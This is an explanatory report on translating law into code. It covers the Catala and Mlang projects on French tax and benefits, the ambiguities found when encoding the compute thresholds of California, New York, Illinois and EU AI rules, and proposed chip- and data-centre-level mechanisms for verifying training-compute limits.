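The team's second trial, on French family benefits, revealed a missing exception of this kind. These benefits depend mainly on the number of children and the household's income and location. The rules fill 27 articles of the Social Security Code, plus executive orders. The Catala version was about 1,500 lines long, including the legal text.

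Merigoux and colleagues compared their program's results with those of the government's online simulator and found no differences. They couldn't check the case of a child in the custody of social services, because the simulator didn't cover it. But its source code was public as part of OpenFisca, the French platform for tax and benefit rules, so they read the 365 lines of Python that dealt with family benefits.

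The team found an error in OpenFisca's code that their tests had missed. Under article L755-12, the income cap on the benefit doesn't apply to families with one child in France's overseas territories. OpenFisca's code lacked this exception, so it would presumably have underestimated the benefit for a well-off family of this kind. The platform's maintainers fixed the code after the team reported the error.

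Merigoux and colleagues describe this as a bug in the official implementation, but they found it in the code behind a public simulator and report nothing about the software used to pay the benefit. Neither Catala's conflict error nor its empty result helped them find it. They had just worked through every article, and when they read the simulator's code they noticed that one was missing. If they had overlooked L755-12, their own program would have made the same mistake without any warning.

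Catala's layout probably helps, since an article with no code beneath it is easy to spot. In OpenFisca, the programmer writes a Python formula in a separate file, so a reviewer has to know the law well enough to notice what is missing.

Two programs can agree on every household tested and still differ on a rare one that nobody thought to try, so the reliability of test results depends on the list of cases. A short list is most likely to miss exceptions for small groups.

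### What the compiler proof covers

The Catala compiler translates a program in several stages before it runs. It gathers the scattered definitions into trees, rewrites them in a small intermediate language built around the evaluation rule, and then turns that rule into features of ordinary programming languages. Merigoux and colleagues proved the last translation correct using F\*, a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a mathematical argument).

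They proved that this step preserves an expression's type, so an amount of money can't turn into a date. They also proved that if the original expression evaluates to a value, its translation evaluates to the matching value. Their first version of this second claim was slightly too strong, and they only discovered it was false while writing the formal proof.

The proof is about 3,500 lines long but leaves out some features of the language. It covers a copy of the translation step rather than the working compiler's own version, which is about 100 lines long. The team compared the two by eye. They did not prove the earlier steps, which they considered routine, or the final conversion into a language such as OCaml.

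A complete proof of the compiler still couldn't show that an encoding matches the law, because the statute doesn't appear in the theorem. The theorem holds for every program in the intermediate language, including one that caps the home-sale exclusion at $25,000. The compiler would translate that program faithfully, and any seller entitled to exclude more than $25,000 would get the wrong answer. To prove that the code matches section 121, someone would first have to state mathematically what section 121 means, and lawyers would then have to check that statement against the text.

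Chataing made a similar point when Catala was still a plan. He wrote that the program follows the law if the annotation reflects it correctly, so checking moves to the annotation, which he wanted lawyers to be able to write, read and verify.

In a small study, the team showed Catala code for the start of section 121 to 18 French law students with no programming experience, and asked whether they could certify that it did exactly what the law says. The researchers had planted a bug by reversing a comparison, so that "at least" became "at most" or the other way round. After a 15-minute question session, seven students said yes, including two who had spotted the bug.

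Merigoux and colleagues call this result very encouraging after a two-hour introduction. It could equally worry anyone planning to rely on such reviews, since five students were prepared to certify code that contained a reversed test. The students were new to both the language and American tax law. The team thinks more training and familiarity with the statute would help, which is plausible, but this study didn't test it.

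COHUBICOL's *Catala*, an outside assessment of the language, raises different doubts. The people writing the code usually have no authority to decide what a provision means, which becomes a problem if others treat the code as an official statement of the law. Courts can also change the accepted reading of a provision without any change to its wording, so someone has to follow case law as well as amendments.

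The assessment also questions the project's stated goal of "semantic equivalence" with the law, because a statute's meaning comes from more than one document. The 365-day year in section 121 is a small example, although the team knew where to look in that case.

### Mlang and the French income tax

France computes income tax with software. The tax authority, the DGFiP, wrote the rules in its own language, M, which dates from 1990. The 2018 version had 92,000 lines of M, plus 35,000 lines of unpublished code in the general-purpose language C that controlled how the rules ran. In a related project to find out exactly what this software does, Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko (2020, *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*) reconstructed M and wrote a new compiler for it, Mlang.

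Working out how M behaves took more than a year, largely because of blank boxes on the tax form. M gives a blank box the value "undef". Adding zero to it produces zero, but multiplying it by a number leaves it undefined, and if a condition is undefined then so is everything that depends on it. M programs therefore add zero in places where it looks pointless. For example, to reject returns from people who tick both "single" and "married", one rule adds the two boxes, adds zero, and checks whether the total is more than one.

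Mlang eventually matched the old system on every case in the DGFiP's private test suite. This is strong evidence that the new compiler reproduces the old one, but it doesn't show whether either follows the tax code. If a programmer misread an article in 1995 and nobody corrected it, Mlang would reproduce the mistake. The Catala team started from the statute, so they could find such errors, but they had to interpret every provision themselves.

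### How far France has adopted Catala

The French state has so far gone further with Mlang than with Catala. By 2020 the DGFiP had formally agreed to start replacing its old compiler, and Merigoux and colleagues expected every French tax return to pass through Mlang within a few years. Switching compilers leaves the rules in M, so officials don't have to translate the law again.

Catala had reached the trial stage by early 2026. Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026) reports two completed proofs of concept, one with the DGFiP and one with the CNAF, the national family-benefits fund. The March announcement doesn't mention any agency using Catala to calculate what people actually owe or receive. A slow start isn't surprising, since French social benefits run on about 6.9 million lines of COBOL, a language from around 1960. Catala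 can produce code in other languages, which should make it possible to replace an old system piece by piece.

Publicodes, a simpler French programming language, has spread faster than Catala. It lets people write rules as short formulas, such as net salary equals gross salary minus contributions. Public simulators built on it run several million calculations a month. They include a site for people starting or running a business and a tool that calculates notice periods for retirement. Like the simulator with the family-benefits bug, these tools mostly give advice, so an agency can adopt one without replacing its payment system.

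### What would carry over to AI rules

Catala's treatment of exceptions would transfer fairly directly to AI law. Suppose a bill requires a report above 10^26 operations, lowers the threshold to 10^24 for models trained on biological data, and raises it to 10^27 for universities. A university that trains a biology model with 10^25 operations falls under both exceptions, and the bill doesn't say which one takes precedence. Anyone who encoded the bill in Catala and ran this case would get a conflict error, and the drafters could fix the text before it became law. Catching such conflicts early seems to me the most promising use, and it wouldn't require any agency to rely on the code afterwards.

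Determining the inputs is harder. The code for section 121 takes as given the periods in which the seller used the property as a principal residence. Someone who divides the year between a city flat and a house by the sea might disagree with the tax authority about which is the principal one, but the program doesn't resolve this question because the taxpayer has already entered an answer. An encoding of an AI rule could likewise take "operations used in training" or "trained solely for safety research" as inputs. It would be easy to write, but it would leave the most disputed questions to whoever fills in the form.

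Tax authorities can tolerate this partly because they have other information. The French tax portal generally shows people a pre-filled form to correct if necessary. A regulator has no comparable figures for a training run unless the developer hands over its logs or somebody has installed a meter.

Catala also helps more when a law has more exceptions and cross-references. It would help little with a bare compute threshold, which has none, and more with a long statute that gives different developers different duties. At the pace of the housing-benefits project, encoding about 100 pages would take one person one and a half to two months, though legal research could take longer for a new AI law because there would be few regulations or court decisions to consult.

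## Reading AI laws as code: "training run", "training compute" and "frontier model"

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on the most powerful AI models, and all three identify those models using the same threshold, 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 for a similar purpose. Each threshold takes one line of code. The wording around it is harder to encode, because it determines whose operations to count, which activities to include, and what makes one model separate from another.

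### California's SB 53

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines four terms that build on one another (full text at the legal database Counsel Stack). A foundation model is a model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". A frontier developer is someone who has trained or started to train a frontier model, and who has used "or intends to use" that much computing power on it. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

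The encoding below marks each line as arithmetic, classification or judgement:

```
foundation_model(M) =
    M's training data set is broad                    # classification
    and M is designed for generality of output        # classification
    and M is adaptable to a wide range of tasks       # classification

operations(M) =
    original training run                             # classification
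    + fine-tuning + reinforcement learning            # classification
    + other "material" modifications                  # judgement

frontier_model(M) =
    foundation_model(M) and operations(M) > 10^26     # arithmetic

frontier_developer(P) = for some model M,
    P has trained M or started to train it            # classification
    and foundation_model(M)
    and (operations P has used on M > 10^26           # arithmetic
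         or operations P intends to use > 10^26)      # judgement

large_frontier_developer(P) =
    frontier_developer(P)
    and last calendar year's gross revenue of P
        and its affiliates > $500 million             # arithmetic
```

The code above departs from the statute in one place. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must have started training a frontier model, and a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A literal translation would return false for a half-trained model, so the statute's words about intention would never have any effect. The code tests for a foundation model instead. The legislature almost certainly meant that, but it is still an interpretation.

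An accelerator can't detect what a developer intends, but a compliance office can read the training plan. The program can therefore take the planned total as an input, much as the British Nationality Act program took the Secretary of State's decision. Someone has to keep that input up to date. If a company plans a run of 0.9 × 10^26 operations and then extends it past the threshold because the model is still improving, it becomes a frontier developer on the day it changes the plan, which may be weeks before any counter reaches the threshold.

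"Integer or floating-point operations" is ambiguous. If a run uses 0.6 × 10^26 of each kind, a program that adds them returns true and a program that tests them separately returns false. The drafters presumably mentioned integers because developers can train models in integer formats. But chips also use integer arithmetic for other tasks, such as calculating memory addresses, and a literal count would include it.

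The statute also counts computing power separately for the model and the developer. Suppose one company trains a model with 0.95 × 10^26 operations, and a second company fine-tunes it with another 0.1 × 10^26. The model's total includes both the original training run and later modifications, so the fine-tuned version, at 1.05 × 10^26, appears to be a frontier model. But neither company has used enough computing power to be a frontier developer, so nobody has any duties for it. A court might instead count only work by a single developer, in which case the fine-tuned version isn't a frontier model. Code that used one variable for both totals would classify the second company as a frontier developer, which neither reading supports.

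### SB 1047, New York and Illinois

The earlier Californian bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have been harder to encode because it also set a cost threshold. The June version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, based on average cloud prices when training began, "as reasonably assessed by the developer" (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024).

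New York initially passed a similar test. Under the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the "final training run" alone had to cost more than $100 million. A second branch of the test covered distillation, or training a smaller model using a larger one or its outputs. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) then replaced these definitions with a near-copy of California's. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adopted much the same test.

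| Text | Operations | Money | Modified models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 version | more than 10^26 | training cost over $100 million | covered if someone fine-tunes a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations |
| New York, 2025 text | more than 10^26 | cost of final training run over $100 million | covered if distilled from a frontier model at a cost over $5 million |
| California's SB 53, New York's 2026 text, Illinois | more than 10^26 | none for the model; revenue over $500 million for a large developer | later work counts towards the model's total |

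A cost threshold makes coverage depend on cloud prices. The 69 million accelerator-hours in the earlier example of a 10^26 run would cost nearly $140 million at $2 an hour but about $97 million at $1.40, so two developers could do identical work a year apart and only one would be covered. "Final training run" is also hard to apply. A developer might spend $90 million on pretraining and then $30 million on reinforcement learning. The cost is $120 million if the two count as one run, but only $30 million if they are separate runs and "final" means "last".

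The June version of SB 1047 also had two definitions that overlapped at a single value. A model fine-tuned with exactly 3 × 10^25 operations met the definitions of both a covered model ("equal to or greater than") and a derivative of one ("not exceeding"). No real run would use exactly that many operations, but a Catala program would report a conflict if somebody tested that value.

New York's 2025 text exempted universities "to the extent that" they were engaging in academic research, but a machine could not detect academic research any more than it could detect safety research. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment also changed the test for the largest developers from computing to revenue. A regulator can look up revenue in a company's accounts. The revenue test introduces a different proxy error, because a well-funded start-up with few customers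 could train an enormous model without counting as large.

Under New York's 2026 text, developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These include a loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury. Suppose a developer plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations but loses control of the model at 0.6 × 10^26, and someone is injured. Because the definition of "frontier model" is in the past tense, the model isn't yet a frontier model if the text is read literally. A program that follows the wording would therefore find no duty to report, though a judge might well disagree.

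Illinois made two small changes that would cause errors if a programmer reused California's code. Its definition of "frontier developer" lacks the words "intends to use", so a company 30% of the way to the threshold is clearly a frontier developer in California but only arguably one in Illinois. California and New York also don't treat sharing a model mainly for "developing or evaluating" it as deployment, and Illinois added "researching" to that list. A developer that gave outside academics access to study, say, how people use chatbots could therefore be deploying the model in California and New York but not in Illinois.

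Illinois also requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format. Software will be able to find and sort the statements in those summaries, but not to determine whether they are true.

### The EU's 10^23 test and its misfits

The EU's AI Act puts documentation and copyright duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. Under the Act, a model is general-purpose if it "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) conclude that no list of tasks could settle whether a model meets this definition, and offer an "indicative criterion" instead. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

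The consultation draft proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission raised the figure after deciding that some of its reference models, which academic and non-profit groups had trained for research, were unrepresentative. The guidelines don't bind providers or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

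A programmer could write the criterion in a minute:

```
probably_general_purpose(M) =
    training_compute(M) > 10^23                       # arithmetic
    and M can generate text, speech,
        text-to-image or text-to-video                # classification
```

The guidelines apply the criterion to ten hypothetical models, and it gives the wrong result for six. One of these transcribes speech and was trained with 10^24 FLOP. It generates text and passes the compute threshold, so the criterion returns true, but it isn't a general-purpose model because it only transcribes speech. The other five generate speech, music or sound effects, sharpen images, or fill in damaged ones. The European Commission chose the examples to illustrate exceptions, so six in ten isn't an error rate. The drafters foresaw these proxy errors and left them for people to correct.

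The guidelines' treatment of the two image models conflicts with their own wording. They treat both as meeting the criterion, although a model that enlarges photographs starts from an image and needn't accept text at all. Code that applied the wording literally would return false for this criterion. The final classification would happen to be right, but for a different reason from the Commission's.

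Default logic seems to suit this arrangement, with the criterion as the general rule and a lack of generality as the exception. A program can apply the criterion, but a person has to decide whether a case is exceptional, which requires the same judgement that the criterion was supposed to replace. This is true in both directions, since a model below 10^23 can still be general-purpose. The exception is also oddly drafted, since it begins "If a general-purpose AI model meets the criterion" and concludes that the model "is not a general-purpose AI model", which a logic program would treat as a contradiction.

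The annex estimates the training compute of eight real but unnamed models of around a billion parameters. One with 3.8 billion parameters comes out at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, below the 10^23 threshold, while one with 600 million comes out at 1.3 × 10^23, above it, because its developer used eleven times as much text. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, suggests the opposite result for these two, since it associates generality with "at least a billion" parameters. For a third model, an image generator, the annex gives "10^23 FLOP", which doesn't exceed the threshold, although the inputs printed beside that figure multiply to 1.08 × 10^23, which would exceed it.

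### The 10^25 presumption and the start of a model's life

Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that put it in this class if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, though the provider can try to rebut the presumption. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model exceeding the threshold or of learning that it will. The second trigger makes a forecast part of the test, as California's "intends to use" does. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate the total compute before the main run begins and, if the estimate is below the threshold, keep monitoring.

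A running total of training compute needs a start and an end. The European Commission dates a model's lifecycle from the start of "the large pre-training run", meaning the foundational run that builds general capabilities. Smaller experimental runs may come before it. Everything the provider later does to the model, even after release, belongs to the same lifecycle. For most projects a programmer could identify the large run by its size, but a developer that trains in several stages of similar length would have to decide which of them count as the large run.

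It is less clear when the count should end. A recital defines the cumulative amount as the compute used to improve the model "prior to deployment", but the guidelines tell providers to monitor the total throughout the lifecycle. Suppose a provider releases a model at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and then uses another 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning. The total passes 10^25 only if the count continues after release, as it would under the guidelines.

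Branches cause a similar problem. A developer might pretrain a model once with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, then make a chat version and a coding version from it, spending another 0.6 × 10^24 FLOP on each. Counted separately, each version has used 9.6 × 10^24. But the guidelines treat later development as part of the same model's lifecycle, and a programmer who took that literally would add both branches to the pretraining total and get 1.02 × 10^25.

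### Modified models and the one-third rule

A company that significantly changes another company's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version. The guidelines' indicative criterion is whether the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot be expected to know that figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is one-third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and one-third of 10^23 for any other model.

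```
limit =
    original_compute / 3      if the modifier knows or can estimate it
    10^25 / 3                 if not, and the original has systemic risk
    10^23 / 3                 if not, and it doesn't
```

The arithmetic is easy, but the result can depend on a judgement about what a company can be expected to know. Suppose a company spends 5 × 10^24 FLOP modifying a systemic-risk model whose original training took 6 × 10^25. If it knows the original figure, its limit is 2 × 10^25, so it isn't a provider. If it doesn't know, its limit is about 3.3 × 10^24, so it is a provider. For a model without systemic risk that took 6 × 10^24 to train, not knowing this figure lowers the limit by a factor of 60. Companies therefore have a reason to ask for the original figure, but the original developer may not want to disclose it.

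The European Commission's *General FAQ* states this criterion more firmly than the guidelines do. According to the FAQ, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than one-third of the original compute. A programmer working from the FAQ would write a fixed rule, while one working from the guidelines would allow that a smaller modification could also make someone a provider if it significantly changes the model.

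### What counts as training compute

The annex to the guidelines gives "training compute" two meanings. For assessing systemic risk, it means the cumulative compute used to train the model. For a model without systemic risk, it means only compute that contributes directly to updating the parameters. Generating synthetic data (training material produced by a model) doesn't directly update the parameters, so it can count towards the 10^25 threshold but apparently not the 10^23 one. A program that uses a single `training_compute` variable for both would therefore contain an encoding error, even though the guidelines use a single term.

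For the cumulative total, the European Commission starts from a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. It then lists particular cases:

| Computation | Does it count? | What it takes to apply |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and other parameter updates | yes | arithmetic, once someone has labelled the jobs |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible | yes, including discarded samples | classification |
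| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | no | classification |
| Training earlier models whose weights go into the new one | yes | classification |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | no | classification |
| Training reward models, which score attempts in reinforcement learning | no | classification |
| "Purely diagnostic" work, such as evaluations | no | judgement |
| Research that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans" | no | judgement |
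| Repeating calculations to save memory | no | arithmetic, if the software logs them separately |

A file that anyone can download is clearly "publicly accessible". A programmer would have to decide whether the term also covers data behind a registration form, data for sale, and data that the developer takes down after a week. The deadline for making the data public is also unclear, which matters to a provider who has to forecast the total before training.

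Compute spent on discarded data is more awkward to classify. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed them all to make the selection. But failed experiments in generating synthetic data don't count if the developer discards the results. Suppose a developer generates ten large batches, keeps one and discards nine. The compute for all ten counts if the nine were rejected samples, but only a tenth of it counts if they were failed experiments. The computation is the same either way, and the developer may not decide which description fits until afterwards.

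The exclusion for human lessons covers exploratory work that leads researchers to a more efficient training method. If an AI agent reads the results and adjusts the method itself, the compute used for the exploratory work no longer helps only through lessons learnt by humans, so on a literal reading it counts. The drafters may not have considered this case, which makes it a good example of open texture.

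Two exclusions in the guidelines would cause serious errors if coded literally. The compute used to train a distillation parent doesn't count, "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". Developers sometimes train a model on its own outputs, which makes the model its own parent, so the program would exclude all the compute used to train it, including pretraining. A human reader would assume that the drafters didn't intend this. The exclusion for reward models has a matching clause. Yet the guidelines also require providers to count any compute that directly updates the model's parameters. If a programmer entered this requirement and either exclusion in Catala as exceptions to the general rule, without ranking them, the program would stop with a conflict error.

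### A model near the line

Providers may use any estimation method, but the European Commission describes two:

```
hardware-based:       C = N × L × H × U
architecture-based:   C ≈ 6 × P × D
```

The first formula multiplies chip time (N chips for L seconds) by peak speed H and utilisation U. In the second, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the fragments into which developers divide text. For each token, the forward pass, which produces a prediction, takes about two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about four.

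The second formula applies to large "dense" language models, which use every parameter for every token. It would overstate the total for the many models that activate only some of their parameters at a time.

For example, a developer might train a dense model with 10^11 parameters on 1.2 × 10^13 tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.2 × 10^13, or 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer also uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate synthetic data and 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning.

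There is one more item. Developers often save memory by throwing away intermediate results of the forward pass, known as activations, and calculating them again when the backward pass needs them. Repeating the whole forward pass costs another two operations per parameter per token, or 2.4 × 10^24. In units of 10^24 FLOP, the totals are:

| | Legal total, data private | Legal total, data public | Raw operation counter |
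|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Synthetic data | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Recomputed activations | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Total | 10.4 | 8.4 | 12.8 |
| More than 10^25? | yes | no | yes |

The developer must notify the Commission if it keeps the data private. Publishing the data lowers the legal total to 8.4 × 10^24, so the presumption no longer applies, even though the model is the same. The guidelines exclude public data because a provider may be unable to tell it apart from other public material. That reason makes sense for other people's data, but here the developer knows exactly how much compute it used to produce the data. If the aim is to find the most capable models, this is a proxy error that a developer can cause deliberately.

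A raw counter reads 1.28 × 10^25 in both cases. That total is wrong for the private data but happens to give the right answer, while for the public data it gives the wrong one. A more precise counter wouldn't help, because the answer depends on why each operation took place and whether a file was available on the internet, which a counter doesn't record. Whether hardware designs can supply that information is a separate question.

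The hardware formula can go wrong in the same way. Suppose pretraining used 10,000 chips for 2.4 million seconds, about 28 days, at a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second each. If the monitoring software shows 40% utilisation, the formula gives 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. But if a quarter of that work was recomputation, the legal total should use 30%, which gives 7.2 × 10^24. The guidelines define U only as average utilisation, so a developer could take the 40% from a dashboard and get a total of 1.08 × 10^25 even with the data public.

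### What the 30% margin does

Officials accept an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. For a report of 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, the true total could be anywhere from 5.88 × 10^24 to 1.092 × 10^25, and the top of that range is above the threshold. The provider compares the estimate itself with the threshold, so it would not have to submit a notification and would only have to keep monitoring. The code would apply the rule correctly to an acceptable figure but might still miss a model that the Act covers.

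Under the same standard, an estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 can't show whether a model is above or below the threshold. The private-data version, with a true total of 1.04 × 10^25, falls in that range, and an honest estimate as low as 8 × 10^24 would be acceptable. The dashboard mistake would also be acceptable, since the true 8.4 × 10^24 is within 30% of the reported 1.08 × 10^25, even though the developer would file a notification that wasn't required. A program could return "undetermined" for any estimate in the range, but the guidelines call for a yes or a no.

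Rounding adds a smaller problem. The European Commission asks providers to report the total to two significant figures, so 1.04 × 10^25 becomes 1.0 × 10^25. If an official's software reran the "greater than 10^25" test on the reported number, the test would return false and the software would reject a notification that the provider was right to send.

### Slips that a literal compiler would inherit

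Software follows minor drafting mistakes that people correct without noticing. In the English text that the Commission approved in draft on 18 July 2025, three stray paragraph numbers make the cross-references after them wrong. One of these numbers is on the comment about the music generator, which should not be a separate paragraph. As a result, the cross-reference for the definition of training compute points to paragraph 115, which concerns the enforcement timetable, instead of paragraph 118. The one for the one-third rule points to paragraph 60, which only introduces the subject, instead of paragraph 63.

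A compiler would stop at some of these references and follow others without reporting an error. Paragraph 28 refers to itself for the Commission's power to refine the test, which is actually in paragraph 29, so a program that followed the reference would loop. One footnote places the 10^25 threshold in Article 52(1) of the Act, which contains the duty to notify, but the threshold is in Article 51(2). Another refers to a footnote 16 in a document whose annex ends with footnote 14.

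That last footnote also contains a substantive mistake. It allows a provider to use the formula 6 × P × D, which leaves out the computation that relates each token to the others in its context, when that computation is negligible. The footnote's test for this is that the number of parameters is well above one-twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. The 2020 paper on scaling laws that the guidelines cite instead compares one-twelfth of the context with the model's width, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model.

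For a context of a million tokens, the printed condition requires more than about 83,000 parameters, which any modern language model has, while the original condition requires a width above about 83,000. A model with a width of 12,000, trained throughout on sequences that long, would do roughly seven times as much work on context as the formula counts, but a program using the printed condition would still accept the formula.

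Text extraction can lose superscripts. In text extracted from the guidelines, 10^25 appears as "1025". The Illinois statute's 10^26 becomes "1026", as does New York's in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate text has "10º26", with a raised "o" instead of a caret. A program that read the threshold as 1,026 operations would classify every foundation model as a frontier model.

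A check that the EU's systemic-risk threshold is higher than its general-purpose threshold wouldn't catch the missing superscripts, because 1025 is still more than 1023, but a test case from the annex would. The model with 3.8 billion parameters should fall below the general-purpose threshold, but without superscripts its total becomes 7.5 × 1022, or 7,665, which is above 1023.

Summaries also introduce errors. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) defines training compute as the cumulative number of floating-point operations "per second", which turns a count into a speed. Code that compared a cluster's speed with 10^23 would never return true in practice, since reaching that speed would take 100 million chips, each running at 10^15 operations a second.

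The European Commission's download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), lists the July approval separately from the guidelines themselves. Programmers should check references against the version there, because paragraph numbers in a draft may not match it. They also need to record which version of the AI Act they encoded. The European Parliament's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the Act, so an encoding from 2025 needs checking against the amended text even if the thresholds look the same.

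## Engineering designs for checking AI rules in chips and data centres

The EU guidelines exclude some operations, so a chip that counted every operation would give the wrong total. Even so, engineers have proposed several ways to turn what chips can record into evidence that a regulator or a rival government could trust. These hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions built into chips or servers that report on or restrict how people use them. Most rely on attestation, in which a device produces a signed record of its state or of what it has run. The signature shows which device produced the record and that nobody has altered it since, but it does not show that the count in the record matches the legal definition.

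### Shavit's 2023 proposal

The later designs build on a plan by Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, whose title refers to a language model from the AI company DeepMind. Shavit wanted governments to be able to check rules on large training runs without learning the developer's secrets. His plan has three parts:

1. Firmware, the low-level software built into a device, occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in a chip's memory. Weights make up most of a model's parameters.
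2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and copies of the weights from along the way.
3. Countries that make AI chips track where they go, so that nobody can build up a large stock unknown to inspectors.

Inspectors choose chips at random and ask the developer for the training transcript that explains each snapshot of the model's weights. The two sides then repeat parts of the training to check whether following the transcript produces those weights. To protect the model, they can compare hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the data. Sampling keeps the work manageable. If a run used 1,000 of a company's 100,000 chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one chip from the run about 95% of the time.

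In this scheme, the chip only stores evidence. Inspectors apply the predicate to the transcript afterwards, so they can test much more than a total. Shavit's list includes properties of the training data, the share of steps that used reinforcement learning, and the finished model's test scores. However, inspectors would learn of a violation weeks or months after it happened. Shavit offered the plan as a set of open problems, not a finished system, and noted that many chips already sold lacked the security features it needs.

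### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the test inside the data centre. Each accelerator would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, much simpler chip called a guarantee processor. This processor would check what the accelerator does, sign statements about it and, if its owners or governments decide, enforce rules.

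A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), recommends placing the guarantee processor where all data entering or leaving the accelerator must pass through it. Petrie and Aarne call this arrangement an interlock. They think the most promising place for outside engineers to build one is the network interface controller, which links accelerators to the rest of the data centre.

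The guarantee processor would issue receipts, which are signed records of what data a chip processed, how it processed the data, and how much computation it used. Processors could then combine these receipts. If three chips contributed 3 × 10^24, 4 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^24 operations to a set of weights, the combined receipt would record a total of 9 × 10^24. The developer could show a regulator a simpler receipt confirming only that the total was below 10^25.

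Adding up the receipts can count the same operations twice. Petrie and Aarne describe a chip that performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip passed on only a running total, the first would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and record 5,000 operations when there had been only 3,000. Each guarantee processor would therefore keep a list with a separate entry for each contributing chip. When a message arrives with the sender's list attached, the processor would add any new entries and update an existing one only if the incoming figure is higher. A list covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is little compared with the data such chips already exchange.

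A compute cap could use the same lists. Petrie and colleagues would have the guarantee processor block any operation that would take a training run over the limit, including one that merges earlier results. In outline, the check might look like this:

```
combined = for each chip, the higher of the recorded counts

if sum(combined) + operations_requested > 10^26:
    block the operation
else:
    run it and update the list
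```

Suppose a developer wants to merge two sets of weights whose lists add up to 0.7 × 10^26 and 0.4 × 10^26. If the lists have no work in common, the merged total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the processor blocks the merger. If both sets grew out of the same early stage of 0.2 × 10^26, the true total is 0.9 × 10^26 and the processor allows the merger. A processor that stored only totals couldn't tell these cases apart.

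This code doesn't test whether the chips are training anything. A large group of chips answering customers' questions would eventually reach 10^26 too, so a cap on training needs a second test to distinguish training from this use. The cap also depends on each accelerator's count. Petrie and Aarne assume that the processor can obtain this count from the chip's counters, from the instructions sent to the chip or, less exactly, from the chip's power use.

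Under Petrie and Aarne's proposal, the guarantee processor would accept new code only if enough of the approved parties, which could be governments, had signed it. Correcting an error in an encoded rule would therefore have to wait for those signatures. Chips could also stop working unless they received a fresh licence every few months, which would force owners to install the updates. Petrie and Aarne also consider a fallback set of rules that nobody could revoke, so that owners would always keep some use of their chips, but they warn that nobody could repair a flaw in those rules without the users' cooperation.

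### Workload certificates

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes a design that starts from what the operator of a data centre declares. When loading a job, the operator states whether it is training or inference, and which memory locations or data packets will hold the model's weights, the training data and the users' data. The operator does not need to declare the code separately because they have to load it anyway.

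The chips' system software then tests the declaration and signs a certificate recording how the job produced its result. This requires secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. Baker and colleagues would also like to use Confidential Computing, which can let two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's. A verifier could then test a developer's model and learn only whether it passed.

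One way to test a declaration is to look at the code and how data moves. During training, chips repeatedly pool their results so that every copy of the model receives the same update, and the cluster's main output at the end is a set of weights. If a job declared as inference showed this pattern, the software could reject the declaration on that basis.

A verifier can also repeat some of the work. For training, the verifier starts from one checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through, and checks that the declared code and data produce the next one. For inference, the verifier reruns a sample of prompts and compares the outputs with the originals. The outputs match exactly only if both runs use the same random choices and the same rounding.

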